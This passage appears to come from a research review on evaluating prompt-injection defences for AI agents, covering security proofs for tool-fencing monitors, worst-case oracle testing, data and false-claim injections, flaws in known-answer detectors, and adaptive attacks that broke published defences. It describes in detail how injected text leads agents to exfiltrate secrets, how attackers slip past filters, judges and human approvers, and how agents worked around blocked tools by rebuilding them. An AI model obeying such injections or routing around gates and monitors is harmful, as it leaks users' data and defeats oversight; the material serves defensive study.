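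### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

A proof also needs a definition of security. A classical one is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for many useful agents. If Alice asks her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker can learn it by requesting one, which violates noninterference even though the assistant has done what she wanted.

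Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent leaks a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker can send the same content in two runs, one with each secret, and see different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair,

the agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ the reference agent leaks (σ₁, σ₂)

The reference runs must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send the reference agent different content. Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request contains an instruction to send Alice's calendar, and her assistant obeys. The reference agent would have disclosed the same information in response to a genuine meeting request, so the definition allows the disclosure. If the injection also obtains a reset code, the agent fails to meet the definition, because no email would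 make the reference agent reveal the code.

Relative security compares which secrets the attacker can tell apart, not how much the attacker learns in one run. Dongol gives the example of an agent that tells the attacker whether a guess at a secret is right. An injection makes it send the whole secret. The agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two secrets, some guess would have distinguished them, even though the reference agent reveals only one bit per run. The agent fails a stricter version, uniform relative security, which fixes the reference agent's input before the secrets are known.

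### The leaky and the fenced summariser

The simplest example in the paper is an agent that summarises an email for Alice. Its plan is to read her private account number, then read the email, then write the summary. The agent also has a Fetch tool for opening web pages, but Fetch is not part of the plan.

The attacker's email tells the agent to open a page on the attacker's server with the account number in the address. The parser turns this text into a call to Fetch with the account number as its argument. The schedule triggers the call as soon as the email has arrived, so the agent opens the page before it writes the summary. If two runs use different account numbers, the attacker's server receives different addresses. The reference agent never opens a page, so it sends the attacker nothing in either run. The injection alone causes the leak, so the leaky summariser is not relatively secure.

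The fenced summariser has the same plan and equally obedient behaviour, but its monitor withdraws Fetch when the agent reads the email. The model still proposes the call, but the monitor denies it, the attacker sees nothing, and the agent then writes the summary.

This monitor is easy to define. It keeps a set C of the tools that the agent may use, and a fixed set R of tools to withdraw:

- It allows a call to tool t if and only if t is in C.
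- After an untrusted read, it removes from C every tool in R.

The fence theorem generalises the example. If R contains every tool an injection can call, and no trusted input puts those tools back into C, then the agent is relatively secure for every plan, every parser limited to the tools in R, and every schedule. The agent also meets the stricter, uniform definition.

The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected text to follow, so both agents take the same steps. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call. The attacker cannot see these denials, and they do not change the monitor. The reference agent can wait during each denial. The attacker therefore receives the same messages in the same order from both agents.

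If a plan gives up the Send tool by calling a lock, it leaves no gap only if it calls the lock before the first untrusted read. If the plan reads the attacker's email, then a secret, and then calls the lock, the model can send the secret before the lock takes effect. Calling the lock just before reading the secret is still too late, because the agent may already have private data in memory from an earlier session.

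In the vendor-checklist case, a fence would withdraw the email tool as soon as the assistant opened the checklist. The assistant could still complete the user's task, which requires no email, but it could no longer email out the bank details in response to the hidden comment. The fence would also have to cover any other tool whose use the attacker could observe.

Dongol formalised the theory in about 31,600 lines using Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, helped generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked them. This gives strong assurance that the theorem follows from the definitions, but it can't establish that a deployed agent matches those definitions.

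### Limits of the fence theorem

The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call. If an injection could make the model run a short program, the program might copy a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. The plan itself would then leak the secret, and a fence on other tools would not stop it. Dongol proves a version for injected programs, but it requires a sandbox that discards whatever the programs write and a fence that covers their reads as well as their calls.

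The schedule must also be fixed in advance. It can depend on how many steps the agent has taken, but not on a secret or on the monitor's responses. The theorem does not cover a model that obeys only when the account number starts with 1, or one that changes its behaviour after a denial. This gap matters because a live model may have both the secrets and the denial messages in its input.

Another assumption is complete mediation, which means that the model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor. An unmonitored browser would violate this assumption. The monitor must also recognise untrusted content when the agent reads it, as Dongol shows with a model of SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. In that attack, a malicious page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction automatically, and ChatGPT then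 sent the user's messages to the attacker. A fence that reacts to web pages but not to stored memories fails against this attack. The fence works if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

The basic theorem assumes an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and it covers only runs that finish. For agents that run indefinitely, Dongol adds the condition that the model can't obey injections forever. Timing can reveal a secret even when the messages are identical. In one example, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send her private data instead. The monitor allows this only if the data matches the approved reply. In that case, the reply goes out one step early, and an attacker who can time it learns that Alice's data matches the reply.

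Most importantly, the theorem covers only leaks. If the hidden comment persuades the assistant to tick off a vendor who doesn't exist, the attacker may learn nothing, and relative security doesn't cover the result. The theorem also excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. These include agents whose model reads each result and then decides what to do next.

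PlanTERS also cannot measure how well a model-side defence works. Dongol considers spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. If the original text can be recovered from the marked text, the attacker can choose a parser that undoes the marking and obeys as before, so the summariser leaks. If the model is assumed to respect the marking, the summariser is secure. Both results depend on what is assumed about the model, and only a live test can show how far that assumption holds for a real one.

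### Why utility needs a separate test

A monitor that denies every call meets the definition of relative security. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and is equally unable to act, so the comparison doesn't reveal the lost functionality. Tests against a worst-case oracle don't reveal it either.

A defence can make an agent less useful in less obvious ways than by blocking everything. One of Dongol's examples keeps untrusted text away from the planner and labels private data so that the monitor can refuse to send it. The agent is secure whatever the model does with the attacker's email, but the monitor also refuses the legitimate reply, because the agent computed it partly from private notes. Similarly, a fence on Send would disable an assistant whose job is to read and answer emails.

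Dongol therefore requires a separate check of task completion. Aljumaily and colleagues made that check for their strictest gate, using live models and no attacks. The larger model completed 99% of its runs both with and without the gate. With 78 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the difference ranges from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 6.

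## How can a live model fail where the oracle did not?

A result of zero successful attacks against a worst-case oracle is reassuring about live models only if the oracle is at least as dangerous as they are in every way that matters. The oracle only waits for an instruction and then obeys it. A live model can also misread its data, try something else after a denial, or do damage in plain text, so each of the four conditions behind the upper bound can fail.

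### Attacks that contain no instruction

The oracle has to recognise everything that a live model would act on. Suppose the vendor checklist contains a false note that one supplier has already passed its database check, but no hidden instruction. A live model that believes the note marks the supplier as checked without consulting the database. An oracle that searches for instructions finds none and does nothing, so the tester records a failed attack.

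Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, examine a version of this in which the false data looks as if it came from a trusted source. Tool results mix data that the tool generates, such as the sender's address on an email, with text that outsiders write, such as the email's body. In a data injection, the attacker's text imitates the structure around it, and the model takes part of it for the tool's own data. In simplified notation, the difference from an ordinary injection is:

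instruction injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

data injection: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

M is the model's output given its instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. The attacker's text A is always in the untrusted data. In the first line, the model behaves as if A were one of its instructions. In the second, it behaves as if A were trusted data from the tool, so the agent still does the user's task but with false data.

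An ordinary program reads a record by exact rules, so a forged record inside an email body remains part of the body. A language model infers structure from appearance, and Choi and colleagues found that it often accepted imitations that an exact parser would reject. In their tests of six models outside any agent, the attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time on descriptions of web pages. An oracle written in ordinary code therefore parses such records more reliably than the model it replaces. The model's misreading violates an assumption behind the upper bound, which is that a live model can fail only by obeying injected instructions.

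To test whole agents, Choi and colleagues added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and compared them with its 935 instruction attacks. They ran the agent on GPT-5.2, alone and with seven types of defence. Without an added defence, instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and data attacks 49.1%. With a defence, instruction attacks never succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. An input filter detected none of the data attacks, and 50.0% of them succeeded. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request only reduced the rate to 45.4%, because the actions usually did match. Progent, the policy-based gate, reduced it to 22.2%, and only the strictest version of CaMeL stopped every data attack.

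These attacks assume that the attacker knows the format of the agent's data, and the agent tests used one model from December 2025. But similar attacks worked on released products. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran an outsider's command after a comment by the outsider made it look as if a project maintainer had recommended the command.

An attacker can succeed with a plain false claim, without forging the structure. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark around such claims. They count planted text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to settle a question that its source has no authority to settle. For example, a buyer in a refund dispute can say why they want a refund, but can't set the amount if the user has told the agent to go by the platform's order record.

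The benchmark has 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases, and the team revised or discarded those that failed review. Each case has one fixed harmful outcome, which the planted text justifies in up to six ways. This gives 1,343 attacks that each use one kind of justification and 90 that combine several. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on five live models, undefended and with seven defences. The table gives mean attack success rates (ASR) across the models, including the rates with a defence that detects and removes suspected injections.

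| What the planted text tries to change | In a refund dispute | ASR, no defence | ASR, detection and removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal | Asks for a larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | Cites a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected consequences | Warns that a smaller refund will backfire | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Claims the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
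| The meaning of the data | Claims the listed amount leaves something out | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | Gives a false authorised amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Only the first row shows the kind of injection that most benchmarks test, and three of the other five kinds succeeded more often without a defence. An oracle that acts only on commands would catch the first kind and any of the others worded as commands, but it would score the rest as harmless.

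The removal defence has a similar weakness. On two of the models, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the data's meaning or the current state. An oracle that also ignores such claims would hide this weakness, because the attacks that got past the defence would fail against the oracle.

False claims don't always change a model's behaviour. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments said some code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the overall ASR without defences ranged from 11.1% to 23.2% across the models. Susceptibility to false claims depends on the model, so it can't be measured with an oracle that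 ignores them.

### Calls that are missing from the list

A tester can avoid the recognition problem by sending a list of harmful tool calls straight to the gate, as Fokou did. The list can include the inflated refund, but only if the tester thinks of it, and the second condition requires the list to cover every harmful call a live model could make.

Calls that use the right tool with the wrong arguments are the easiest to overlook. Examples are the tampered refund and, in *ToolFence*, a payment to the wrong account. In live runs behind Progent, Zhang and colleagues counted 116 such calls proposed by GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined. Progent blocked eight, all through checks on the arguments rather than the choice of tool.

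Live agents also react when a gate blocks them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and agent software on 89 command-line tasks under restrictions like those in a company network. In the strictest setting, the agents could reach only approved websites and write to only a few folders. They rarely gave up on the tasks that remained solvable, where the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 denials each.

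Many agents looked for another route. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of one model on two tasks and traced nearly all the extra cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code. These tasks contained no attacker, so the study shows how persistent agents are in legitimate work, and a hijacked agent may be more or less persistent.

Repeating an identical call does nothing against fixed rules that ignore earlier calls. It matters when the gate includes a person or a language model, whose answer may change. Suppose a judge wrongly allows a harmful call 3% of the time, and its errors are independent. A harness that submits the call once will find a 3% success rate. An agent that tries ten times will succeed with probability

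1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that refuses a call once is likely to refuse it again. The true figure would then be below 26%, but it could still be well above 3%.

An agent can also spread the harm over several steps, which *AGATE* (2026) calls a compositional attack. Reading a file, editing a setting and forwarding a message may each be legitimate but together send private data to an outsider. A harness that submits calls one at a time, each in a fresh session, can't detect this. A longer list of test calls doesn't solve the problem either, because 20 permitted calls can form 8,000 three-step sequences.

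Some simulated models cover part of this range. Aljumaily and colleagues assume in their simulation that the agent retries after half of all denials, but a worst-case agent would retry every time. Dongol's proof also leaves gaps. It excludes models that react to denials and tools whose reply depends on the call, such as an attacker-run search engine that could tailor its results to the agent's query.

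### When delivery, defence or scoring differs

The third condition is that everything outside the model stays the same, which is hard to arrange because a live model affects its surroundings. For example, an agent looking for a way around a denial may open pages that a scripted oracle never visits, and so read injected text that never reached the oracle.

Human approval is a harder case, because a live model can influence the person who is supposed to check it. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked the user before running a command. But each agent also explained its request, and the explanation repeated the model's mistake, so the user saw a plausible account of a maintainer's fix. Choi and colleagues argue that many users would approve the request. The simulated reviewer in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiments catches a preset share of violations, however persuasive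 the request is. An oracle that explains nothing makes the reviewer's job easier than it would be in practice.

An automated check may not help a human reviewer much. The model that compared the agent's actions with the user's request sent 14 of the 108 data attacks to the reviewer, but only one of its warnings gave the right reason, and the rest pointed to something unrelated.

Scoring can miss harm that consists only of words. Breitinger and colleagues study investigators who use language models to examine seized devices, where the suspect may have written most of the text. In one of their three demonstrations, planted text changed the model's reported conclusion. This requires no forbidden tool call, so an action gate has nothing to block. Other studies define success more narrowly. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts an attack as successful only when an unauthorised call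 reaches the tool. That is reasonable for a study of gates, but it leaves out false conclusions in a report.

If a tester scores both the oracle and the live model on tool calls alone, the upper bound holds only for harm done through unauthorised calls. A score of zero does not rule out other harm. In 38 of the 90 cases in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the harm lies in free-form text, such as the body of an email that the agent is authorised to send. To score these cases, code extracts the relevant passage and a language model judges whether it contains the attacker's change. On a sample of runs, the automatic scores for tasks and attacks agreed with human annotators 97.2% of the time.

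### When obedience helps the defence

The last condition is that more obedience never makes an attack fail. Known-answer detection breaks it by design. This defence uses a language model's weakness for injected instructions to find them:

1. The defender picks a random string, the key.
2. Before the agent reads an untrusted document, the defender sends the document to a separate detector model, with an instruction to ignore the document and repeat the key.
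3. If the reply contains the key, the defender treats the document as clean and passes it to the working model.
4. If the key is missing, the defender assumes that the detector followed an instruction in the document, and flags it.

The detector therefore catches an ordinary injection only if it follows the injected instruction. If it ignores the instruction, it returns the key, and the document passes to a working model that may follow the instruction. DataSentinel, a system of this kind, uses a detector deliberately trained to follow injected instructions more readily. It achieved near-perfect accuracy on the attacks known at the time.

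Now suppose a tester replaces both models with a simulated one that obeys an ordinary injection with probability p, independently each time. The attack succeeds only if the detector resists and the working model obeys:

P(success) = (1 − p) × p

With full obedience (p = 1), the success rate is zero. With p = 0.9 it is 9%, and with p = 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 25%. The supposed worst case therefore gives the defence a perfect score and misses attacks that succeed against less obedient models. This happens because the working model and the detector are given the same level of obedience. If the working model always obeys but the detector keeps its real error rate, the result is again an upper bound on the success rate of the attacks tested.

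Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a deeper problem. The defence assumes that only a detector that follows the defender's instruction will return the key. But the key is in the same input as the attacker's text. An injected instruction can therefore make the detector return it, and the attacker doesn't need to know the key in advance. Against such an attack, the chance that the detector misses the injection is

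P(missed) = ε₁ + ε₂

Here ε₁ is the chance that the detector follows the defender's instruction, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows the attacker's. Following either instruction leads to the same answer. Training the detector to be more obedient lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. If the detector always follows one or the other, ε₁ + ε₂ = 1, and it misses every attack of this kind at any level of obedience.

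In practice, detectors are less consistent than that. Choudhary and colleagues tested DataSentinel's trained detector with injections for seven language tasks, such as spam detection. It caught fewer than 13% of the attacks for six of the tasks, and only 1.5% for one of those six. For the seventh, summarisation, it caught 53.5%, perhaps because the developers had used that task in training. The attacks both evaded the detector and misled a working model up to 88% of the time. The attacker needed no access to the models' weights, but had to know how the defender words the detection instruction.

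The result of an oracle test of this defence therefore depends on which attacks are included. A fully obedient detector catches every ordinary injection but misses every injection written for this detector. Documents containing false claims also pass as clean. As Breitinger and colleagues point out, a claim gives the detector no instruction to follow, so the detector returns the key.

### What it costs to repair the oracle

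Arguably, only a narrow oracle would miss most of these failures. A broader one could change the arguments of expected calls, retry, combine steps and write false reports. A proof could cover every sequence of calls. Both approaches work to some extent, but a defence that passes such a test or proof often has to block legitimate tasks too.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate whose rules can refer to earlier events. A rule can, for instance, allow a change only once or only after the customer has confirmed it. They proved that for any history of calls, the gate allows a call only if the written policy allows it. This guarantee holds even if the model retries or rearranges its calls. Like the fence theorem, the guarantee requires complete mediation. It also requires the gate to have correct information about the accounts and records involved.

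The next experiments ran live models behind the gate. On a customer-service benchmark without attackers, undefended agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, while gated agents carried out none. When the gate explained its denials, task success didn't change significantly. On a second benchmark, with prompt injections, the policy let agents read data but not change anything. The gate cut the success rate of direct injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

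The policy caused most of that loss, not the proof. Completion stayed the same in the benchmark's telecom tasks, where legitimate requests don't require any changes. If the proof's assumptions held, the attacks that still succeeded must have used calls that the policy allows, or no call at all.

CaMeL shows a similar trade-off with data injections. In tests by Choi and colleagues, its strictest version cut the attack success rate to zero, but utility fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. A lighter defence, which adds random labels to the names of data fields so that attackers can't imitate them, kept utility at 83.3%, but 28.7% of attacks still succeeded.

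The refund case shows how defending against the oracle can make an agent less useful. An oracle that can propose any amount will defeat every gate that allows refunds but has no access to the correct amount. The developer can block refunds, which makes the agent useless for disputes. Alternatively, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the gate can accept each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it, which here is the order record. This keeps the agent useful, but only where such a source exists, and there usually isn't one for the wording of an email or a report.

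A tester who keeps a narrower oracle can still check which of the conditions fail:

| Condition | What breaks it | Effect on the oracle's ASR | Check that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The oracle recognises the attack | False data or claims without an instruction | Too low | Run the same texts on a live model, or send the resulting calls to the gate |
| The oracle can make the same harmful calls | Changed arguments, retries, harm split into steps | Too low | Log what live agents do after a denial, and add it to the oracle |
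| Delivery is the same | The live agent opens different sources | Too low if it reads more injected text, too high if it reads less | Record which injected text reached the model in each run |
| The defence is the same | The live model's explanation persuades the reviewer | Too low | Show human reviewers approval requests from live runs |
| Scoring covers the harm | False statements in reports or emails | Too low as a measure of all harm | Compare the final text with the correct records |
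| Obedience never helps the defence | A detector that works by obeying injections | Too low for ordinary injections | Vary the obedience of the detector and the working model separately |

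## Does the bound cover attacks that were not in the test set?

If a tester repairs the oracle so that every condition holds, the bound applies to any live model, but only for the attacks on the list or, at most, for attacks drawn from the process that generated the list. A real attacker can go outside that process by studying the defence and then designing or searching for an attack that beats it. This is called an adaptive attack.

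In the checklist case, suppose all 280 test attacks try to email the bank details to an outside address, and the gate denies every one. If the attacks are independent draws, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.1% on the success rate of such attacks. An attacker who learns that the gate checks only emails can tell the assistant to copy the details to a shared folder instead. Against an obedient model, that attack succeeds every time, and the 1.1% limit, though correct for the email attacks, does not cover it.

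### Average and maximum

A test on a fixed list measures an average, while an adaptive attacker looks for a maximum:

average = (1/n) Σ S(aᵢ, d)

maximum = max S(a, d), over every attack a that the attacker can find within a budget B

As before, S(a, d) is the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d. The budget may limit attempts, computing time or money. The average can be close to zero while the maximum is 100%, because one attack that always works barely raises the average when thousands of others fail.

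The order of events also differs. A developer can adjust the defence until the attacks in a fixed test set fail, as Fokou did with Shield's rules, but in deployment the attacker responds to a defence already in place.

The oracle inequality still holds for an attacker who uses only the best attack in a set, but the tester has to find a set that is certain to contain whichever attack the attacker chooses.

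Even a small set of attacks can show the gap between the average attack's success rate and that of the most effective one. Aljumaily and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smaller of their live models, a summarising task with an injected instruction in six kinds of wording. Without a defence, the model obeyed 14% of the time on average, but 50% of the time for the most effective wording. With only 24 samples per wording, the true figure for the most effective one could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. They estimate that an attacker who knows the most effective wording would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a more than 99% chance in ten.

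Repeated attempts matter for stronger models too. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so the single-attempt rate greatly understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

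### What adaptive attackers found

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce forbidden content. The defences used special prompts, training, input filters or secret checks like the one in DataSentinel. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

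Their automated attackers propose texts, score the system's responses and revise the most promising texts. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, with a limit of 800 queries to the system per case. The last column covers only the cases in which the search succeeded.

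| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (input filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard (input filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (reruns the agent with a different request) | 0% | 89% | 20 |

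PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores against the fixed attack but failed in most cases against the search. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A tester using only the fixed attack on that model could not have learned whether any of these defences worked.

Even the search missed attacks that people found. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios used for both, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. The result of a search is therefore only a lower limit on how successful attacks can be, and a better search may succeed where one has failed.

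These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the defence and how much from searching harder. An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), makes that comparison for two defences. It tested eight defences on 100 cases, using agents built on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to the models and used an algorithm to optimise the injected text. One of the defences paraphrases untrusted text before the agent reads it. Against this defence on the Llama agent, injected text succeeded 8% of the time when it was optimised without regard to the defence and 54% of the time when it was optimised against it.

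Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence that Zhan and colleagues tested. By comparison, ordinary attacks from a fixed list succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent. The study assumed that the attacker had full access to the model, which is generous to the attacker, and it didn't test combinations of defences.

Attackers may not need much expertise to adapt to a defence. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants could read the code of three defences, including DataSentinel and MELON, and write attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

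### The output filter that never failed

One defence appears to have survived a long adaptive attack in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a study by the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. The paper recommends Swept AI's own tools, so the company has a commercial interest in its conclusions. The study tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 direct injections, all intended to extract three secrets from an assistant's system prompt. The automated attacker sent ten prompts per round and developed the most successful ones further.

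Five of the defences, each tested alone, leaked severely within 300 rounds. Some of them had looked much stronger in short tests. A defence that places security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt had only trivial leaks, in 0.4% of attacks, over the first 25 rounds, but it leaked the secrets in round 277. Because a leak can't be undone, the defender should care more about that one reply than about the average.

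The two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The study tested each of the two in three runs of 5,000 attacks. It gives the total as 15,000, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. A combination of all the other defences leaked in 0.5% of 5,000 attacks, and none of those leaks were severe.

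The filter's score of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring code both look for exact copies of the secret. If the model encodes or paraphrases the secret, the reply passes the filter, but the scoring code doesn't count it as a leak. The study acknowledges this limitation. The score also guided the attacker's search, so an attack that produced an encoded leak would not have raised the score, and the search would have been less likely to develop it. The test supports the claim that the filter blocks exact copies, which the filter's design already implies.

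### Searching for words and searching for actions

Against an agent with an action gate, an attacker has to find text that makes the model propose a harmful action, and a harmful action that the gate allows. These are separate searches. If the gate is ordinary code that looks only at tool calls, then

max over texts t of P(model M obeys t, and the gate allows a harmful result) ≤ max over call sequences c of [the gate allows c, and c achieves the goal]

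The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true for some sequence and 0 otherwise. The right side doesn't depend on the model or the text, so if no permitted sequence of calls achieves the goal, no wording can achieve it through tool calls.

Nasr et al. and Zhan et al. searched mainly for wording that would make a model follow an injected instruction. This search is pointless against a worst-case oracle, which follows injected instructions however they are worded. Searching for wording that defeats a model-side defence requires a live model.

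The oracle lets a tester search faster and more thoroughly for actions that a gate fails to block. An attacker working against a live model has to persuade it to try each action, so a failed attack may mean only that the persuasion failed. With the oracle, every attempt reaches the gate. *Sapien* reports that its rule-based policy checks take less than a millisecond per step, so a tester can try many sequences of calls.

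Some gates contain a language model that reads untrusted text. Shield has a judge model, and Progent can use a model to revise its rules as the task proceeds. The wording of an attack then matters again, because it may mislead the gate's model even if the agent's model is assumed to comply. A tester can keep the gate's model live and search for text that misleads it, or assume that it always fails. Input filters also require a search for wording, because the attacker has to find text that gets past them.

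### Making a worst-case test adaptive

A tester can turn a fixed worst-case test into an adaptive one by replacing the list of calls with a search:

1. Give the attacker the gate's policy and a goal.
2. Let the attacker propose any sequence of calls.
3. Run the sequence through the real gate and return the result, including any denials.
4. Repeat until the attacker achieves the goal or the budget runs out.

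Aljumaily and colleagues did a limited version of this with a simulated attacker that kept rewriting the arguments of its calls. The attacker had up to 25 attempts, with three variants in each, and kept a record of which ones the gate had blocked. The variants came from a library of known tricks. Of the 33 that would have caused harm, a simple list of allowed tools let through 27, the naive argument checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the strictest gate 1. An attacker with a trick outside the library might do better.

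*Sapien* uses a broader search. Its model-written policies specify which sequences of calls the agent may make and how their arguments must relate to earlier results. The security test assumes that the agent is hijacked, that every check by a language model during the task passes, and that any part of the policy derived from the attacker's data permits everything.

For each combination of task and attacker goal, the test first checks whether the policy forbids a tool that the goal requires. If it does, the attack must fail. If the benchmark supplies a known sequence of calls that achieves the goal and the policy allows that sequence, the attack succeeds. For the remaining cases, another language model is given the policy and searches for a permitted sequence that achieves the goal. People decide any cases still unresolved.

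Sapien's policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote them. A list of allowed tools blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers wrote attacker goals that use the same tools and data as the user's task. Sapien's policies blocked 64.6% of those 212 attacks, and the list of allowed tools blocked 32.4%. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but one would expect a drop when the attacker chooses goals to get around the defence.

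Most of the successful attacks (82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) relied on content that code can't judge, such as a false statement in a file the agent was supposed to write.

This test is adaptive in its choice of actions but not in its choice of goals. The attacker's success rate is an average of maximums:

(1/n) Σ over task–goal pairs g of max over call sequences c of [the policy allows c, and c achieves g]

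A real attacker can also choose the goal, including one that a benchmark doesn't count. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules for a gate. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the benchmark counted no successful attacks through the gate. But some injected payments still went to the wrong recipients among the user's existing payees, and the benchmark didn't count these as successful attacks.

### A protocol for defences outside the model

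Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out defences such as CaMeL that fix a plan before reading untrusted data. In most of their scenarios, an injection couldn't change the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. They suggest testing these defences on tasks where the plan does depend on untrusted data.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol to fill this gap. They work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools based on such defences, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. The protocol covers defences with available code, such as Progent, and assumes that the attacker knows the policy. It calls for four kinds of attack:

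- text optimised against the specific gate
- false information about where data came from
- attempts to persuade a user to approve a harmful action
- attempts to leak information through side channels, such as error messages.

The tester measures attack success, the utility lost compared with an undefended agent, the number of approval requests and the extra computing cost.

The first run was much narrower than the protocol. It tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. The researchers wrote one adaptive attack by hand. They presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step to try to get the model that updates Progent's policy to permit it.

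| Environment | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. This may be because the gate is robust or, as Narisetty and colleagues suggest, because the milder wording meant to mislead the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. The run can't separate these effects, but a tester could by replacing the agent with a worst-case oracle and leaving the policy model live. Every harmful call would then reach the gate, and the result would depend on whether the attack had changed the policy.

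The workspace results provide no evidence about Progent, because the attacks failed there even without it. Three repetitions gave similar results, but they used the same tasks and attack. The defence also reduced task completion under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude only that Progent withstood this attack. They didn't test optimised text or attacks restricted to actions the policy already allows.

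### Does enforcement outside the model generalise better?

There is good theoretical reason to expect the bound to cover attacks that were not in the test set. The gate is ordinary code, so a new wording can't change its rules, even though it can always change what a model does. If an agent satisfies the fence theorem's assumptions, the theorem rules out additional leaks whatever the attacker writes.

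The live results fit this account. Aljumaily and colleagues used their runs with the larger model to estimate how often an attacker would succeed with the most effective kind of attack against each defence. With a warning in the prompt, the estimate rose from 77% after one attempt to 85% after ten. When untrusted text was also marked, it rose from 44% to 60%. With the strictest gate, it stayed at 8%, because repeating the same fixed attacks didn't succeed on any new tasks.

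*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which an automated attacker repeatedly revised its text against a live model. Code enforced a fixed policy while the model generated its output. No attack succeeded when the policy was ideal. When a language model chose the policy, flaws in its choices let the attacker succeed in about 10% of banking scenarios, a higher rate than with fixed attacks.

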